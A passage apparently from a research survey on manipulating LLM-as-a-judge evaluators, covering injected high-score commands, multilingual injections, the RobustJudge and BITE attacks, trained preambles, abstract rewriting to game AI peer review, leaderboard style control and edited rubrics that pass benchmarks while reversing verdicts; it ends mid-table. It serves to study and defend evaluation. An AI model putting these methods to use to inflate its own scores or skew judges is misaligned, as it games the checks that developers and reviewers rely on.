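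A plain command to give a high score succeeded 66.7% of the time against Gemma-3-4B, 60.1% against Llama-3.2-3B, 57.5% against Gemma-3-27B, 32.4% against GPT-4 and 29.8% against Claude 3 Opus. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates attack text and keeps the versions that work best, raised the success rate by 7 to 15 percentage points against every judge except Llama-3.2-3B, where it did slightly worse than the command.

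Another attack came from a Kaggle competition in which participants wrote essays to make LLM judges disagree. The winning entry put a string of long, rare words before its command. When Maloyan and Namiot tried this, it worked less well than the plain command on all five of their judges. Making judges disagree may require a different method from raising one judge's score.

The plain command succeeded in 63.4% of trials on a human-preference dataset but 38.9% on code review. Attacks developed on one open model succeeded on other open models 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, but at most 35.2% carried over to GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. A majority vote among seven different models reduced the success rate to between 10.2% and 19.3%, depending on the attack.

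In some of these experiments, the attacker could also change the judge's instructions. Averaged over judges and tasks, text placed in the answer succeeded 35.7% to 53.2% of the time, and changes to the judge's instructions succeeded 47.2% to 68.5% of the time. The overall averages fall between the two, which suggests that the figures for individual judges combine both kinds of attack. If so, those figures overstate what someone who only submits an answer could achieve.

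### Injections in eight languages

A filter that looks for suspicious English phrases will miss the same instruction in Thai. *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* (Vo, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in several languages on relevance judges, which use pointwise scoring to rate how well a passage answers a search query. Compared with human ratings, GPT-OSS-20B overrated 22% of the passages without any injection, and Qwen3-32B overrated 26%.

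Researchers added either an instruction to the judge or words from the search query to passages, in Arabic, English, Hebrew, Irish, Russian, Swahili, Thai or Vietnamese. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, an English instruction raised the share of overrated passages to 69% and a Russian one raised it to 38%, while Irish and Swahili instructions had no effect or slightly lowered it. Qwen3-32B was vulnerable in more languages. Its share rose to 62% with Russian, 54% with English and Vietnamese, and at least 31% with every other language.

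Repeating the query's words had a smaller but steadier effect, with rates of 25% to 31% for GPT-OSS-20B and 30% to 38% for Qwen3-32B across the eight languages. The technique resembles keyword stuffing, in which a website repeats popular search terms to rank higher.

Translation can also weaken an attack. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that translating English injections into German, Spanish, French or Chinese made 74% of them less successful. The target was a Gemini 2.0 agent that held private data, but the result fits the pattern for GPT-OSS-20B, where English instructions worked best by a wide margin.

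Vo and colleagues also tested PromptArmor, a defence in which a language model deletes injected text before the judge reads the passage. It removed instructions in any language and brought the error rates close to normal. It usually missed the query words, because they do not look like instructions. A version modified to look for query words removed nearly all of them, but distracting text that read like a natural passage still raised Qwen3-32B's error rate to as much as 35%. When a passage contained no injection, the filter sometimes deleted or changed legitimate content.

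### RobustJudge: fifteen attacks under the same conditions

Each of these studies used its own judges, tasks and attacks. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Songze Li, Chuokun Xu and colleagues built a single framework, RobustJudge, and used it to test 15 attacks and seven defences with 12 judges. The judges included GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, general-purpose open models and models trained specifically for judging.

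The eight tasks were translation, summarisation, three kinds of coding task, mathematics, logic and knowledge recall. Each had only 20 to 30 examples, so one example could change a success rate by three to five percentage points.

Eight attacks followed fixed recipes, including a plain request for a high score, an order to ignore the criteria, a claim that the evaluation was already complete, an invented favourable assessment and a long run of filler. The Combined Attack put several of these together. Automated methods produced the other seven, including Raina and colleagues' universal phrase, Zheng and colleagues' imitation of the template, GCG, and three methods (AdvEval, PAIR and TAP) that repeatedly rewrite the text based on the judge's outputs.

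In pointwise scoring, Li and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it raised the score at all, after correcting for changes in the answer's quality. In pairwise comparison, the judge compared the attacked answer with a reference answer in both orders, and the attack counted as successful whenever the judge did not choose the reference. The table gives the results for translation.

| Judge | Combined Attack, pointwise | Combined Attack, pairwise | Average of 15 attacks, pointwise | Average of 15 attacks, pairwise |
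|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 100% | 28% | 60% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 60% | 72% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 63% | 71% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 72% | 65% | 30% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97% | 3% | 61% | 4% |

The Combined Attack was the most consistent in pointwise scoring, probably because it succeeds if any one of its parts does. The invented assessment had success rates of about 90% with four of these judges and 60% with Llama-3.1-8B. AdvEval and PAIR also remained strong. GCG and the universal phrase mostly stayed below 50%, but Li and colleagues limited GCG's search steps to save computing time and used a fixed universal phrase instead of repeating Raina and colleagues' search. Those two results therefore reflect reduced versions of the attacks more than the methods at full strength.

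Pairwise comparison was again harder to manipulate, and attacks on the largest of these judges, Llama-3.3-70B, almost always failed. But the attacked answers had to beat good reference translations, and the same inserted text might succeed more often against a mediocre rival.

Translation and summarisation were generally the easiest tasks to attack. With Qwen2.5-7B, the Combined Attack succeeded on every translation but on only 36% of the knowledge questions. Li and colleagues suggest that fluent wording is easier to fake than correct knowledge. But the same attack fooled Llama-3.1-8B on every mathematics example. The researchers switched off the quality correction for mathematics, logic and knowledge, so the pointwise rates are not fully comparable across tasks, even within this study.

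### What the defences stopped and what they cost

Li and colleagues tested the defences on OpenChat-3.5, where the 15 attacks had succeeded about 60% of the time. Putting markers around the answer, repeating the judge's task after it, or warning the judge about manipulation left the average success rate between 61% and 63%. All three defences add instructions, which the inserted text can contradict.

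Retokenisation randomly splits words into smaller fragments before the judge reads them, which disrupts attacks that depend on an exact sequence of tokens. It reduced the average attack success rate to 16.7%. The Combined Attack still succeeded every time, and an attack labelled "Empty" succeeded 90% of the time. The other 13 attacks averaged below 5%.

These results are hard to interpret because retokenisation also stopped plain English requests that remain readable after the text is split. The judge may have given all fragmented text lower scores, whether or not it contained an attack. Retokenisation's lead also depends on the quality correction. Without it, the average score change on a scale from 0 to 1 was +0.07 with retokenisation and about −0.2 with each of the other three defences.

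Li and colleagues did not test retokenisation on honest answers, but they cite earlier research in which it made models perform worse on ordinary inputs. Its effect on a judge's accuracy therefore remains unknown, and a developer would need to measure it before relying on the defence.

The detectors also flagged many honest answers. The best one used a language model to judge whether a text was meant to override the evaluation. It caught 65% of the attacked answers, but the published accuracy figures imply that it also flagged one in three honest answers. Two perplexity filters flagged 57% and 60% of the honest answers, and their overall accuracy was close to chance.

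A false-alarm rate of one in three would make the language-model detector impractical on a site where attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 submissions contain an attack. The detector would catch about 65 and wrongly flag about 3,300 honest ones, so 98% of its alarms would be false.

It was also much better at spotting strange text than plausible text. It caught every GCG string and 97% of the template imitations, but only 33% of the invented assessments and 13% of AdvEval's rewritten answers. A stronger model might do better. The detector that Yang and colleagues tested in 2026 caught every prompt injection they tried, though that result doesn't show how many honest answers it would flag.

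### The template, the judge and a commercial service

Changing the judge's template affected the results as much as any of these defences did. With Mistral-7B, the claim that the evaluation was already complete succeeded 37.5% of the time under a basic template and 96.3% under the Arena-Hard one. To optimise a template, Li and colleagues then varied one component at a time, such as the criteria or the requirement to explain the verdict, and kept the changes that made this attack less successful.

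Across four judges and three attacks, the average attack success rate was about 7% with the new template, compared with 19% to 25% with three existing templates. Most of the gain came from Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Attacks on OpenChat-3.5 succeeded slightly more often with the new template than with two of the existing ones (6.1% against 2.1% and 3.1%), even though the researchers had used that judge to optimise it. A template that protects one judge may therefore need retesting on another.

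The choice of judge made less difference. JudgeLM-13B, an open model trained for judging, had an average pointwise attack success rate of 69.0%, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o and 75.2% for DeepSeek-R1. The gap between JudgeLM-13B and GPT-4o is too small to rank them with so few examples. DeepSeek-R1 also made larger errors when an attack succeeded, so its ability to reason at length offered no obvious protection.

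Li and colleagues also tested PAI-Judge, a commercial judging service from Alibaba. The handwritten attacks had little effect, and the attacked answers still scored 2 out of 10. But adding text from PAIR followed by long, irrelevant filler raised the score to 8, and the attack also worked on the premium version as the filler approached 2,000 letters. The researchers reported the flaw to Alibaba before publishing. This demonstration does not estimate how often such an attack would work, but it shows that a judge that passes standard tests may still be vulnerable to a combination nobody has tried.

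### Why the success rates are not comparable

The studies of JudgeDeceiver (about 90%) and of Maloyan and colleagues' attack on the verdict (about 31%) measured different things, so their figures don't show that JudgeDeceiver is three times as effective.

| Study | Judges | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Raina and colleagues | FlanT5-XL, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 | Average rank of the attacked text |
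| Shi and colleagues | OpenChat-3.5, Mistral-7B | Attacked answer chosen, averaged over positions |
| Maloyan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Falcon3-3B | Verdict changed to the attacked answer |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Three open models, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus | Score moved by at least 2 points, or verdict changed |
| Vo and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-32B | Passage rated above its human label |
| Li and colleagues | 12 judges | Any corrected rise in score, or failure to choose the reference |

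Changing the definition of success can halve an attack's measured success rate. Maloyan and Namiot's genetic search succeeded 73.8% of the time with Gemma-3-4B by their main measure, but it changed the verdict in only 35.6% of cases. With GPT-4, the figures were 45.7% and 26.3%. Under a lenient definition, an attack can count as successful even when scores do not improve. In RobustJudge, the instruction to ignore the criteria had a 57% success rate with Llama-3.1-8B on translation, although the average score fell slightly.

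The judges in Vo and colleagues' study overrated more than a fifth of the passages before any attack, so only the increase above that rate reflects the injection. Similarly, RobustJudge's pairwise measure includes cases in which the judge would have rejected the reference without an attack.

Studies can also use the same name for different attacks. In their own experiment, Maloyan and colleagues measured success rates of 22.8% and 24.1% for JudgeDeceiver. They describe it as a universal template that requires no access to the judge's parameters, whereas Shi and colleagues used gradients to optimise a separate sequence for each question. Even with the same judge, results can differ widely depending on the set-up. When OpenChat-3.5 chose between answers, GCG succeeded about 30% of the time in Shi and colleagues' tests but never in RobustJudge's translation test, where the search was shorter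 and the rival was a reference translation.

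## Rewording an answer to suit the judge's taste

BITE, an attack by Yang and colleagues, edits an answer's style, mostly its length, tone and layout, and keeps the versions that score best. It gives the judge no instructions and inserts no optimised strings. In their 2026 tests, the OpenAI detector caught every prompt injection but flagged none of the answers BITE produced.

### How BITE chooses its edits

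Yang and colleagues collected eight biases from earlier research on LLM judges and turned each into an instruction for a small helper model, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B. The helper could make an answer more cheerful, pad it with redundant sentences, or rewrite it as structured data. It could also add headings or bold type, an emoji, an irrelevant fact, an invented book citation, or a claim that earlier evaluators had rated the answer highly.

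An attacker with a limited number of queries has to divide them between trying new edits and repeating those that have worked. Statisticians call this a bandit problem, after a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. It is a contextual bandit problem here because the attacker sees the question and the current answer before choosing each edit.

Each round of the attack has five steps:

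1. The program picks an answer at random from a pool of up to three. At first the pool holds only the original.
2. An embedding model converts the question and the answer into a list of numbers, *x*.
3. The program calculates a value for every edit *b* and chooses the edit with the highest.
4. The helper model makes the edit, and the judge scores the new answer.
5. The program records the change in score, adds the new answer to the pool and, if the pool now holds more than three, drops the lowest-scoring one.

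The value in the third step is

$$x^\top \hat{\theta}_b + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_b^{-1} x}$$

The first term is the gain that a linear model predicts from the edit's past results. The second favours edits that the program has rarely tried on similar text, and α sets how strongly. The attack needs only the judge's score, not its probabilities or parameters, and stops after 25 rounds.

A judge's taste is unlikely to be linear. Yang and colleagues prove that the loss from treating it as linear grows in proportion to the mismatch. But with eight edits and 25 rounds, the program can try each edit only about three times, and the bound is far too loose to be of much use for so short an attack.

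### What BITE gained

The judges were the same five that Yang and colleagues used to test the null model. They scored answers to prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard-Auto, either individually on a scale from 1 to 9 or by comparing each answer with one from GPT-4o, with the pair presented in both orders.

BITE raised the average score by 2.01 with Qwen3-235B as the judge, 1.91 with DeepSeek-R1, 1.73 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.36 with o3-mini and 1.35 with Llama-3.3-70B. The best rival attack on each judge raised it by between 1.10 and 1.86. Like the null model's gains, these averages combine grades with pairwise results. The average grade alone rose from 6.4 to 8.5 on AlpacaEval and from 6.1 to 8.5 on Arena-Hard.

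Yang and colleagues report an overall success rate above 65%, counting any rise in score as a success. Their stricter measure requires a gain of at least one point or a verdict that flips in the attacker's favour. The table shows the stricter measure for objective questions, where facts should decide the score. The three alternatives are a single rewrite for fluency and clarity, repeated rewrites of the same kind, and edits drawn at random from BITE's menu.

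| Setting | One rewrite | Repeated rewrites | Random edits | BITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, pointwise | 64.1% | 78.3% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| AlpacaEval, pairwise | 32.7% | 49.5% | 64.7% | 69.5% |
| Arena-Hard, pointwise | 70.2% | 86.5% | 91.2% | 95.8% |
| Arena-Hard, pairwise | 54.0% | 69.6% | 69.3% | 76.9% |

Random edits did nearly as well as BITE, so most of the effect comes from the menu and the 25 attempts. The bandit adds one to eight percentage points. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the attack keeps the best of many scores and an LLM judge can give the same text different scores. Luck can't explain all of it, though, because the repeated rewrites had as many attempts and usually did worse.

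The judges' tastes only partly overlapped. Yang and colleagues regressed changes in score on changes in 18 style features and found that longer answers and more italics were associated with higher scores from all five judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B also rewarded special characters, which o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 penalised. Answers tuned to one judge often failed with another, so BITE works best when the attacker can query the judge that will score the answers.

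BITE also compared well with JudgeDeceiver, the gradient-based injection attack from the previous section. With Llama-3-8B as the judge, BITE gained 1.48 in 25 rounds and JudgeDeceiver gained 1.00 in 600 steps. With Qwen3-8B, JudgeDeceiver gained slightly more, 2.00 to BITE's 1.91. On a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, BITE gained 2.00 and JudgeDeceiver gained nothing. Yang and colleagues attribute this to JudgeDeceiver optimising the first words of the judge's reply, because a reasoning model begins with its reasoning instead of a verdict.

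### Training a model to write the instructions

BITE edits an answer that already exists. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) instead changed the preamble (or system prompt), the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's question. They trained a small model to write preambles for a second model, whose parameters stayed frozen. They showed the judge only the second model's answer.

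For each training question, the small model wrote two preambles, *p* and *p′*. The frozen model answered the question once under each, and the judge, Cohere's Command R+, graded the answers from 1 to 10. Training then minimised

$$L = \left( R - R' - \beta \left[ \ln \frac{\pi(p)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p)} - \ln \frac{\pi(p')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(p')} \right] \right)^2$$

where *R* and *R′* are the two grades, π is the probability that the small model now gives a preamble, and π_ref is the probability it gave before training. The loss is zero when the small model has shifted its probabilities towards the better preamble by an amount proportional to the difference in grades. A low β demands a large shift for a small difference. Alazraki and colleagues set it at 0.03, which let the preambles drift a long way from ordinary prose.

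They tested the result on MT-Bench, again with Command R+ as the judge. They compared it with other attacks, including Raina and colleagues' universal phrase and several edits similar to those BITE chooses from.

| Model answering | No attack | Best rival attack | Trained preambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.61 | 7.93 |
| Command R (35B) | 7.83 | 7.95 | 8.18 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.17 | 8.22 |

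The gains over no attack were 0.64, 0.35 and 0.16 points. Repeated runs of the same setup varied by up to about 0.1, so the lead over the best rival is clear for the two Command models but not for Llama.

The preambles carried over to other judges much better than BITE's answers did. They raised Command R7B's average grade from 7.58 to 8.07 with GPT-3.5 as the judge, from 6.40 to 6.71 with GPT-4o-mini, and from 9.02 to 9.44 with Claude Haiku. None of these judges was used in training. On Arena-Hard, which is scored from 0 to 100, the gain was 3.5 points with Command R+ and 1.2 with GPT-4. One likely reason the preambles carried over better is that BITE fits each answer to one judge's reactions, whereas a preamble writer trained on many questions learns general habits that several judges reward.

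Some of the preambles read like a plan for a good answer. Those from the Llama model repeated the same phrases. When Alazraki and colleagues trained it without a written instruction, it produced apparently meaningless characters that still raised the scores. The preambles don't appear in the answer, so filters that inspect answers have little to detect. A perplexity filter tuned to flag at most 5% of honest answers missed 90% of answers written under a trained preamble, but only 4% of answers with the universal phrase.

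Sixteen annotators who knew the possible attacks did no better, marking 14% of the preamble answers as attacked and 12% of the honest ones. But they caught 96% of the answers with an invented citation and all of those with a claim that the answer was popular. BITE can use both tricks, so a reader who knows what to look for would probably notice some of the answers that OpenAI's detector did not flag.

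### Abstracts rewritten for AI reviewers

Some scientific conferences now use LLMs in peer review, which gives authors whose papers might be rejected a motive to word them to suit the LLM. AAAI, a large AI conference, has added LLM-written reviews to its first round. Yang and colleagues also tested BITE on peer review, but according to their appendix they edited the reviews, so the test reveals little about what an author could achieve by rewording a paper.

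Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, changed only the abstract, which made up about 3.5% of a conference paper. Their main test used 80 rejected papers, half written by people for the machine-learning conference ICLR and half written by AI systems for the Agents4Science conference. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini scored each paper separately from 1 to 10 using ICLR's rubric.

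In each round, a language model wrote four new versions of the abstract, and the AI reviewer scored the whole paper with each one. If the best version scored higher than the current abstract, it replaced it in the next round. Five rounds took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper. The researchers tried three strategies: paraphrasing the abstract without changing its meaning, rewriting it from a summary of the paper, and presenting the contribution more assertively (overclaiming).

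They collected eight reviews of each paper before the attack and eight after it. An attack counted as successful if the average rating rose and a one-sided statistical test gave a probability below 5% that chance alone would produce such a rise. The best of the three strategies succeeded on about 38% of papers. Ratings for those papers rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini.

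Selecting for successful attempts can inflate both results. With a 5% significance threshold, three independent attempts using useless rewrites would give a paper up to a 14% chance of at least one false success, well below the observed 38%. The gains of 1.31 and 0.88 exclude papers on which the attack failed, so the average gain over all papers would be lower.

The success rate for improving papers was above 50% for those the AI reviewer had initially rejected and below 30% for borderline ones. Chance probably explains part of this difference, because a paper with unluckily low first reviews would tend to score higher the second time even with the same abstract.

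When a different model or review prompt scored the rewritten papers, the attack succeeded less often, but successful rewrites still gained about as much. On one paper where the ordinary search had not found a significant gain, using about 17 times as much computing power raised the score by roughly another point.

Rewriting was less effective on journal papers. On 20 published articles from *Nature Communications*, it succeeded 20% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash, for an average gain of 0.66. With GPT 5.4 Mini, it succeeded on one paper (5%), which is what chance alone would produce. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the abstract had less influence because these papers were more than twice as long.

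Kaneko (2026), in *Paraphrasing Adversarial Attack on LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, ran a longer search with stricter limits on the wording. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and each attack used 2,048 reviews. On papers written for ICLR 2025, the average score rose from 4.2 to between 5.2 and 6.4, depending on which model wrote the paraphrases and whether it was given the full paper. Ordinary paraphrasing, not guided by the reviewer's scores, raised the average only to 4.6. Kaneko had selected papers that scored below half the maximum, so part of the rise may again be because some first scores were unluckily low, but that can't explain why the attack raised scores more than ordinary paraphrasing of the same papers.

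### Telling manipulation from better writing

A better layout can make an argument easier to follow, and ICLR's rubric scores presentation separately. A higher score after a style edit is therefore not enough to show manipulation. Researchers also have to show that the edit left the quality unchanged, and the four studies went about this differently.

| Study | Limits on the edit | Check on the result |
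|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Instructions to preserve the meaning | Similarity scores from an embedding model and GPT-5 |
| Alazraki and colleagues | None on the answer | Accuracy on maths and reasoning, blind human ratings |
| Li, Zhang and colleagues | Only the abstract changes | A language model's check for equal meaning, in one strategy of three |
| Kaneko | Only the abstract changes, with limits on similarity and perplexity | Three annotators compared the meaning and naturalness of 64 abstracts |

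Yang and colleagues' check is the weakest. The original and final answers had an average embedding similarity above 0.9, but this mostly shows that they covered the same subject. An invented citation adds a false statement while hardly changing the subject. GPT-5, however, rated the citation edit lowest for preserving meaning, at 0.72 on a scale from −1 to 1, and rated padding 1.00.

Kaneko's annotators rated how well the optimised abstracts preserved the original meaning. The average scores were 1.7 to 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 2, about the same as for ordinary paraphrases. Changes in the claims are therefore unlikely to explain the higher reviews, but clearer prose might explain them.

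The best evidence comes from Alazraki and colleagues, who measured answer quality directly. Expert annotators who did not know about the attack gave Command R7B's answers an average of 6.22 out of 10 without the preambles and 6.24 with them, while the judge's average rose by 0.64. On maths and reasoning questions, accuracy across all three models was slightly lower with the preambles (44.2% against 45.9%), yet the judge's scores for these questions were among those that rose most. The attacked answers set out their reasoning in neat sections with headings, and the judge, Command R+, appears to have rewarded this layout even though it had reference answers.

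The rewritten abstracts are a less clear case. Li, Zhang and colleagues told the rewriting model to improve clarity and precision, which an author might also do when editing by hand. They argue that clearer writing can't be the main cause because the ratings for soundness and contribution rose more than those for presentation, even though the experiments hadn't changed. This is suggestive, but a good abstract can help a reviewer recognise sound work. Blind ratings by human experts, like those for the preambles, would be a better test.

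A benchmark's operator can't tell from the finished text why its author made an edit. The operator can instead estimate how much a style feature affects the verdicts and remove that effect from everyone's score.

### Correcting for length and formatting

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how Chatbot Arena began to do this. The method, style control, adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

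$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = s_A - s_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \dots$$

Here *s* is a model's strength, as before. Each *z* measures how much two answers differ in one feature, and each γ is that feature's effect on the votes. The fit estimates the strengths and effects together, and the leaderboard ranks models by strength alone.

LMSYS chose four features: length, headings, lists and bold type. For each, it divided the difference between the answers by their total and then rescaled the result. A 20-token difference gives a ratio of about 0.02 (20/1,020) between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 (20/60) between answers of 40 and 20 tokens, which reflects how much more noticeable the difference is between short answers. AlpacaEval's length control instead divides the difference in length by its standard deviation, then applies a function (the hyperbolic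 tangent) that keeps the result between −1 and 1. Past a certain point, making an answer longer therefore barely changes the correction.

A small example shows what the extra terms do. Suppose models A and B are compared 200 times. In half of the comparisons, their answers are equally long, and each model wins 50. In the other half, A's answer is longer by one unit of *z*, and A wins 65. A wins 57.5% overall, so the plain Bradley-Terry model puts A about 53 points ahead of B on the leaderboard scale.

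With a length term, the fit has to match both halves. The first gives

$$s_A - s_B = \ln \frac{50}{50} = 0$$

and the second gives

$$0 + \gamma = \ln \frac{65}{35} \approx 0.62$$

The two models now tie, and the regression attributes A's extra wins to length.

Now suppose that A also writes in a warmer tone than B every time, and that this alone wins it 60 of the 100 comparisons in which the lengths match. The fit then gives

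$$s_A - s_B = \ln \frac{60}{40} \approx 0.41$$

which is a lead of about 70 points. The regression has no term for tone, and A's tone is always the warmer, so the whole effect counts towards A's strength.

Style control can also take away credit for real quality. If A's longer answers contained explanations that readers needed, A deserved its 65 wins. LMSYS acknowledges that length and quality may rise together in its data, which come from ordinary votes, and it proposed randomised trials to separate their effects.

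In the Arena data, length had a coefficient of 0.249, and none of the formatting features exceeded 0.031. One unit of extra length would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 56%. When LMSYS removed length from the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with lists also tend to be longer. The estimated effect of one feature depends on which other features the regression includes.

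In August 2024, with all four controls, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. These shifts don't show that any developer set out to exploit voters' taste.

### Biases missing from the first list

In 2025, Arena expanded its style controls to include the number of emojis and the tone of the answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the answers into five categories of tone, and very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. The new controls moved Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick down the ranking and Claude 3.7 up.

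Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a rival voting leaderboard, found that users tended to prefer slower answers, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Longer answers did better here too. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. After the leaderboard applied all its corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth.

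A change in how a site collects votes can create new biases. In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons partway through. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, voters in these comparisons favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. When Arena began counting these votes in May, it added a term for each bias to the regression.

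### Defences tested against BITE

Yang and colleagues adapted style control to LLM judges by predicting each score from features such as length and headings, then subtracting the predicted effect of style. This correction made almost no difference. On AlpacaEval, the average grade of BITE's answers went from 8.55 to 8.57, and a non-linear version with all 18 features lowered it only to 8.48.

They conclude that BITE exploits subtler preferences than these features capture. That fits poorly with their finding that length raised the scores all five judges gave. The mismatch may arise partly because the earlier regression compared versions of the same answer, whereas the correction was fitted to raw scores across many questions, where differences in difficulty could hide the effect of style. Arena's method also estimates style and model strength together, so the test doesn't show how well that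 method would resist BITE.

Another defence used GPT-4.1-mini to look for signs of manipulation in the judge's written explanations by rating how much each one focused on style. On AlpacaEval, it flagged 79.5% of attacked answers and 80.8% of unattacked ones, so its warnings did not help detect attacks. On Arena-Hard, it flagged 2.8% of attacked answers and 6.4% of unattacked ones.

Varying the judge's instructions worked better. BITE's average gain fell from 3.11 points to 1.77 when each judgment used one of three paraphrased prompts, chosen at random.

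The most effective defence was to have a language model strip the style from every answer before it was judged. This reduced BITE's lead over the unedited answers from 2.2 points to 0.4 on AlpacaEval, and from 2.4 to less than 0.1 on Arena-Hard. Kaneko found a weaker effect in peer review, where paraphrasing the optimised abstract again undid part of the gain.

Rewriting requires an extra model call for every answer and can lower the scores of honest ones. It reduced the scores of unedited Arena-Hard answers by 0.6 points on average. Rewriting also discards formatting that a reader may value, so it suits a benchmark that measures only content. Yang and colleagues consider it inappropriate for peer review.

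## Changing the judge through its rubric, its training data or later objections

Stripping the style from answers, as Yang and colleagues did, protects a judge only against changes to the answers. An attacker can also change the judge by editing its rubric, planting examples in its training data or disputing its verdicts, none of which improves the answers.

### A rubric that passes its benchmark

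Developers often revise a rubric to make it clearer. They test the new version on a benchmark, a set of comparisons with trusted verdicts, and adopt it if the judge agrees with those verdicts as often as before. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that an edited rubric can pass this test and still change the judge's preferences on other material, which they call the target domain.

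Their name for the effect is rubric-induced preference drift. If *A*(*R*) is the judge's rate of agreement with the trusted verdicts under rubric *R*, an edited rubric *R′* causes drift when

$$A_{\text{bench}}(R') \ge A_{\text{bench}}(R) - \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad A_{\text{target}}(R') < A_{\text{target}}(R) - \tau$$

Here ε is a small tolerance, and τ is the smallest fall in the target domain that counts as drift.

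The attacker in their experiments could change only the rubric, not the judge's parameters, the prompts or the answers. Qwen3-14B was the judge, and DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the rubrics. The search ran for four rounds, each with the same steps:

1. The program tests every candidate rubric on a random sample of comparisons from both domains.
2. It discards candidates that do clearly worse than the original on the benchmark, and keeps up to ten of the rest, favouring those with the lowest accuracy in the target domain.
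3. For each of these, it collects benchmark comparisons that the judge got wrong and target comparisons that the judge got right.
4. It shows both groups to DeepSeek-V3 as mistakes and asks for a better rubric. The verdicts it supplies are correct for the benchmark and reversed for the target domain.

DeepSeek-V3 was not told that some of the verdicts were false, so it wrote what looked like ordinary improvements. Finally, the program tested up to 30 candidates on new comparisons. It chose the one with the lowest target accuracy among those that did at least as well as the original on the benchmark.

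The table shows how often Qwen3-14B agreed with the trusted verdicts on a final set of comparisons that the search had not used.

| Benchmark and target domain | Benchmark accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, then real-world prompts from Chatbot Arena | 72.8% → 73.2% | 61.9% → 52.4% |
| UltraFeedback, then creative writing from Chatbot Arena | 72.8% → 72.1% | 59.1% → 54.5% |
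| PKU-SafeRLHF, then RMB (both on harmlessness) | 68.6% → 70.6% | 82.6% → 54.7% |
| Anthropic's hh-rlhf, then PKU-SafeRLHF (both on harmlessness) | 67.4% → 69.1% | 69.8% → 62.7% |

On RMB, the judge went from agreeing with five verdicts in six to doing little better than chance, while its benchmark score rose. The same rubric also lowered the RMB accuracy of other models acting as the judge, from 82.2% to 60.5% for Gemma-3-27B and from 73.1% to 54.3% for DeepSeek-V3.

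Some of the drift occurs without an attacker. When Ding and colleagues tuned a rubric on the benchmark alone, target accuracy fell by 1.5 points on Arena's real-world prompts and 4.7 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, but rose by 2.4 points on RMB. Deliberate search mattered most on RMB. Randomly generated rubrics lowered accuracy there only to 80.2%, even though the program picked the most damaging one that passed the benchmark.

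### What the edited rubrics rewarded

The edited rubrics looked sensible. Under those for helpfulness, the judge had to prefer direct answers, penalise padding and break ties in favour of the shorter answer. Under those for harmlessness, it had to treat a plain refusal as safer than one with an explanation.

One prompt asked the chatbot whether it cheats at games. Under the original rubric, the judge preferred an answer that denied cheating and explained why cheating is unfair. Under the edited rubric, the judge preferred a bare denial, on the grounds that it engaged less with the premise.

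Reviewers would probably have approved the edits. In blind comparisons, two LLM evaluators consistently preferred the edited rubrics to the originals, and human judges also favoured them, although each evaluator made only 30 judgments per rubric.

Part of the fall on Arena prompts may be a correction of length bias. Ding and colleagues measured drift from a fixed set of verdicts, which for the two Arena domains came from voters, who tend to prefer longer answers. A rubric that correctly penalises padding will disagree with such voters. A developer would still want to know about the change, because the benchmark did not reveal it.

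A judge's verdicts are also hard to predict from the wording of its rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of individual criteria for evaluating health conversations. The verdict should have reversed every time, but it did in only 16.8% of cases for answers written by Gemma and 32.2% for answers written by LLaMA. A verdict may stay the same after a large change in the criteria and change after a small one, which is why the attack depends on testing many candidates.

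### From the judge's labels to a trained model

An edited rubric can do lasting damage if a developer uses the judge to label training data. Ding and colleagues had Qwen3-14B label 20,000 pairs of answers from each domain, once under the original rubric and once under the edited one. They then trained two copies of a model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, without a separate reward model.

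DeepSeek-V3 compared the two copies' answers to new prompts. If the choice of rubric made no difference, each copy would win about half the time. The table gives the win rate of the copy trained on labels from the edited rubric, for Llama models with 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Tested on | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
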